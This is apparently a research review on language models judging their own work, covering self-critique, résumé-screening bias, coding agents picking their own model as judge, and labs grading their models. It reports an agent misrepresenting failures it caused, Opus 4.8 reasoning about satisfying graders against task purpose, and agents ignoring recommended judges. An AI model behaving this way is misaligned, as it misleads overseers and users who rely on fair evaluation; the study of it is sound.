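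*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) avoided part of this problem by giving different reviewers the same solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad maths problems, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
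| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Here the self-critic's main fault was seeing errors that did not exist. Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 right answers. It kept 15 of them anyway, and the three it changed all became wrong. Tanveer did not have Gemini review other models' answers, so it may be a strict reviewer in general rather than biased against its own work. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could make a sound solution look incomplete. Of GPT-oss-20B's reviews, 16% were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which helped keep its false rejections low. The improvement from GPT-oss-20B's reviews over no review was statistically significant, but their lead over self-review was not.

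A second model may be most useful alongside self-review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the combination did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Claude. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes.

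## Self-judging in products, benchmarks and AI laboratories

A model can end up judging its own writing by accident, such as when a job applicant polishes a résumé with the same model the employer uses to screen applications. AI developers also deliberately have their models grade and train themselves. Evidence from these settings is closer to everyday use than the tests described so far, but it usually lacks the controls needed to separate self-preference from other causes.

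### Résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied the first case with 2,245 real résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before language models came into wide use. The researchers removed the summary from each résumé and had nine models write new ones from the rest of the document. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and picked the one it judged stronger.

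The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human-written one. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 96.3 percentage points, so the model chose its own summary 98% of the time. Every judge except the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, favoured its own summaries.

The models may have written better summaries. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The adjusted bias was still 67 to 82 points for the six larger models, but only 28 for Mistral 7B and close to zero for Llama 3.2 1B. At 82 points, a judge picks its own summary 91% of the time. The adjustment is imperfect because it doesn't measure whether a summary makes a good case for the candidate.

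The researchers also hired 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the people preferred the human-written one. This is better evidence that the models' preference is undeserved, though each person judged only 30 pairs.

Many applicants ask a model to improve text they wrote rather than to write it for them. When the models revised the human summaries, the adjusted bias of the six larger judges fell but was still large, at 47 to 69 points.

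#### Preference for any model's summary

Much of this preference seems to be for model-written text in general. Xu and colleagues also had three of the models compare their own summaries with each other's. The table gives the unadjusted results as the share of pairs in which each judge chose the first model's summary.

| Summaries compared | Chosen by the first model | Chosen by the second model |
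|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 49% |

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than DeepSeek-V3 did, so there is no sign of self-preference between those two. An applicant judged by GPT-4o would have done better using DeepSeek-V3 than GPT-4o. The other two rows fit self-preference, but in both, Llama chose the two models' summaries almost equally often, so it may just have been worse at telling them apart.

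None of the three models significantly favoured its own summaries over another model's, with the human verdicts as the standard. A moderate bias is still possible. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 12.9 points, with a 95% range from −21.9 to 47.3.

The results also depend on how the models produced the text. When they revised the human summaries, GPT-4o preferred the other two models' revisions to its own, while Llama favoured its own over GPT-4o's by 33 points after the adjustment for style.

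#### Who gets an interview

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. In each simulation, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human-written summary and once with one written by the judge. The judge then picked four of the ten résumés for an interview. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each occupation.

They report that candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. But their chart shows the percentage for model-written résumés minus the percentage for human-written ones. If these are shares of the four shortlist places, a gap of 60 points means that model-written résumés took four times as many places as human-written ones (3.2 versus 0.8).

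The simulation didn't include résumés by any other model, so it can't show that an applicant needs the same model as the employer. It also didn't adjust for how well the summaries were written. No real employer took part, and a recruiter would normally compare different candidates for a particular job. The simulation is better evidence that people who write their own summaries may lose interviews than of how many they lose.

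#### Two remedies

The first remedy was to instruct the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written each résumé. The second was a majority vote among the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table shows the adjusted bias against human summaries, in points.

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
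| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Xu and colleagues designed both remedies to weaken self-recognition, but the results don't show that the remedies work this way. The instruction mentions AI in general, so it could equally have reduced a preference for any model's writing.

The committee's reduction in bias is less impressive than it looks, because two members voting at random would achieve much of it. Suppose the judge picks its own summary 91% of the time and the other two members each pick at random. The committee picks the judge's summary when both of them choose it, which happens 25% of the time, or when only one of them does and the judge agrees, which happens 50% × 91% = 45.5% of the time. The total is 70.5%, so the bias falls from 82 points to 41. Random votes would also make the committee worse at finding the better summary. An employer should therefore check a committee's accuracy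 as well as its bias, and use members that can judge a résumé.

### Coding agents that appoint the judge

*The Quiet Bundling* (2026) began in a university class. The instructor had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a "council" in which five companies' models discuss a question and a chairman model writes the final answer. Claude Code always made Claude the chairman. The paper reports follow-up experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

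Claude and Codex each graded 25 short Python programs, which the researchers had labelled at random as the work of Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or left unlabelled. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code labelled as its own. Claude gave about the same grades under the Claude and Codex labels, while Codex rated code labelled as its own slightly above code labelled as Claude's. Both gave their highest grades to code labelled as human.

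This result differs from the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which the label "your own selection" raised scores. Perhaps labels matter less for code because there is more to check. Pombal and colleagues found, without using any labels, that GPT-5 was lenient towards its own failed programs. The result with random labels doesn't conflict with that finding, because such labels don't test how an agent treats code it actually wrote.

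The agents did favour their own companies when they chose which model a program should use. In 25 programming tasks, each had to add a feature that called an outside AI model. When free to choose, Claude used Anthropic's software development kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. The researchers then told each agent that the rival's kit was faster and better documented, citing invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's kit 88% of the time.

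The researchers also asked the agents to design the evaluation for 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or deciding a patent application. When the agents could name any model as judge, both almost always chose their own. When the prompt recommended the main rival as the more reliable judge, Codex generally accepted the recommendation, while Claude appointed itself 92% of the time.

Claude's persistence seems to come mostly from Claude Code, the tool in which the model ran. Claude Code adds its own instructions and a list of "skills", one of which concerns programs that use Anthropic's models. Without the tool, Opus 4.6 chose itself as judge in 7% of cases, compared with 92% with it, and chose Anthropic's software kit in 16%, compared with 88%. In one of the software-kit tasks, the skill appeared in the model's written reasoning as a reason for choosing Anthropic. The researchers found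 no such explanation in the judging scenarios, so the cause is less certain there.

An agent that grades fairly when it sees a label can therefore still create the conditions for self-preference if it picks its own model to judge a set of answers that includes that model's. A developer who asks an agent to build an evaluation can avoid this by naming the judge in the request and checking the finished code, since Claude Code often ignored a judge that was only recommended.

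### Professional work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on work that its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background as a new employee and had one attempt per task, with no human help. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff score the models by the criteria they would use for a human colleague. The best models met 65% of these criteria.

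The November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

These scores don't show how the models would rate their own work. To test this, Epoch AI could ask each model to choose between its own output and better human work. But a model might choose its own output because it favors model-written work in general, or because it fails to detect what makes the human work better. Epoch AI could also ask it to compare the same human work with another model's output, similar in quality to its own. If it rejected the human work just as often, the fact that it wrote the first output would not explain its choices.

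An example from the October round shows why poor judgment is a serious possibility. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, though its own set-up had caused them. A model that misses such a flaw would probably overrate the report, whether or not it knew the report was its own.

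### Released models trained on their own verdicts

Several developers have said that they use a model's judgments in training, usually alongside other sources of reward. In Bai and colleagues' constitutional AI method, a model compared answers for harmlessness, but people supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The feedback model was separate from the model being trained, so the latter was not strictly rewarding itself.

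The Chinese developer DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3's own votes on its answers as a reward for open-ended questions, according to the company's technical report of December 2024. Fixed rules or tests supplied the reward for questions with a definite answer, such as many maths and programming problems. DeepSeek also compared the model's judgments with an existing set of labelled answer pairs. The model did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and better when it voted several times.

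These checks give some assurance that DeepSeek-V3 was a competent judge, but less assurance that it judged its own answers fairly. The labelled pairs test how well a judge ranks other models' answers, and repeated voting removes random errors but not consistent preferences. DeepSeek credited self-feedback with a large improvement on subjective evaluations. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for its published scores on open-ended writing, so preferences shared by the two models could account for part of any gain.

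Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used more outside evidence to train the judge in Kimi K2. Its 2025 technical report describes a copy of the model, the critic, that compares pairs of answers using written criteria. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during the main training with answers to problems that a program could check. Learning to recognise correct solutions was meant to also improve the critic's judgment of writing and advice, which a program can't check.

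Moonshot's criteria also forbid answers from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good answers. Both habits could please a judge without improving the answer. The second rule covers the kind of self-praise that did the most damage when Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bonus for it. Such rules work only against habits that the developer has already noticed. Moonshot warns in its report that the criteria may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain.

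Updating the critic should help it catch new mistakes in maths and programming, but it is less clear how much this helps with essays. A critic could become very good at spotting wrong sums and still favour its own phrasing, because training on checkable problems would not penalise that preference.

Neither company's report gives the figures needed to tell whether self-preference affected the finished model. The reports don't state how much of the total reward came from the model's own verdicts, or how often the judge accepted bad answers as training went on. They also don't compare the released model with one trained the same way but with an unrelated judge. That comparison would be expensive for a large model, and preference leakage would make it hard to find a truly unrelated judge.

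No developer appears to have published a production training run that isolates the effect of self-preference. The harm that Zhou and Wang measured in small models therefore can't be assumed for DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, whose developers mixed several kinds of reward. Those models perform well, but that doesn't show the self-judgments were harmless, since the other rewards could have produced most of the improvement.

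### Laboratories that grade their own models

Laboratories also use their models to evaluate finished models. A biased grade at this stage doesn't change the model, but it can mislead the company and the public. Even a few points can matter, as Pombal and colleagues showed with HealthBench.

One safeguard is to repeat part of the grading with another company's model. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used Claude to grade several companies' models on whether they treat requests from opposing political sides alike. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts.

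Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading the even-handedness of Llama 4, and Anthropic's staff read the answers to find out why. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude marked down. In some of these pairs, Llama 4 gave one side a real answer and told the other only that the issue was complex. In others, it helped both sides but argued clearly better for one.

The disagreement doesn't look like simple favouritism. If Claude had greatly overrated its own answers, the largest gap between the graders' scores should have been for Claude, not Llama. Claude's stricter reading of even-handedness also seems reasonable. But a company's grader may apply the same standard the company trained its models to meet, and a rival trained differently would then score lower. Anthropic also reports that it calculated Claude's grades from token probabilities but had only GPT-5's printed answers,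 so it could not match the two graders' thresholds exactly.

#### Older Claude models grading newer ones

Anthropic relied on its own models more heavily in the safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. According to the system card, Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts so that staff could look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's constitution. Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals also took part in the automated audits, which comprised about 2,600 sessions.

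Critics have objected that models from one family, with similar training, may share assumptions and blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the assessment is right. Anthropic acknowledges that scores from Opus 4.7 may reflect that model's biases, but cites its label test as evidence that self-preference had little influence. That test changes only the stated author, so it can't detect errors that Opus 4.7 misses because it would have made them too.

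Self-preference can't easily explain why Opus 4.8 scored higher than earlier Claude models on 8 of the 15 measures of how well it followed the constitution. A preference for Claude in general would have raised all their scores, and a preference of Opus 4.7 for itself would have worked against the new model. The objection is stronger against a claim that the overall risk is very low, because that claim depends on the graders noticing most of the bad behaviour. A blind spot common to all Claude models would lower every count of that behaviour.

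Claude graders found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, and signs of exploiting that awareness in about 0.5%. The results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that any model reading transcripts would miss some of this behaviour.

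Outside tests provide a partial check. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, also evaluated Opus 4.8. The institute ran some audits similar to Anthropic's on a smaller set of scenarios. A more direct test of the objection would have people and unrelated models grade a random sample of the transcripts that the Claude graders had passed, because checking only the flagged transcripts would miss failures the graders overlooked.
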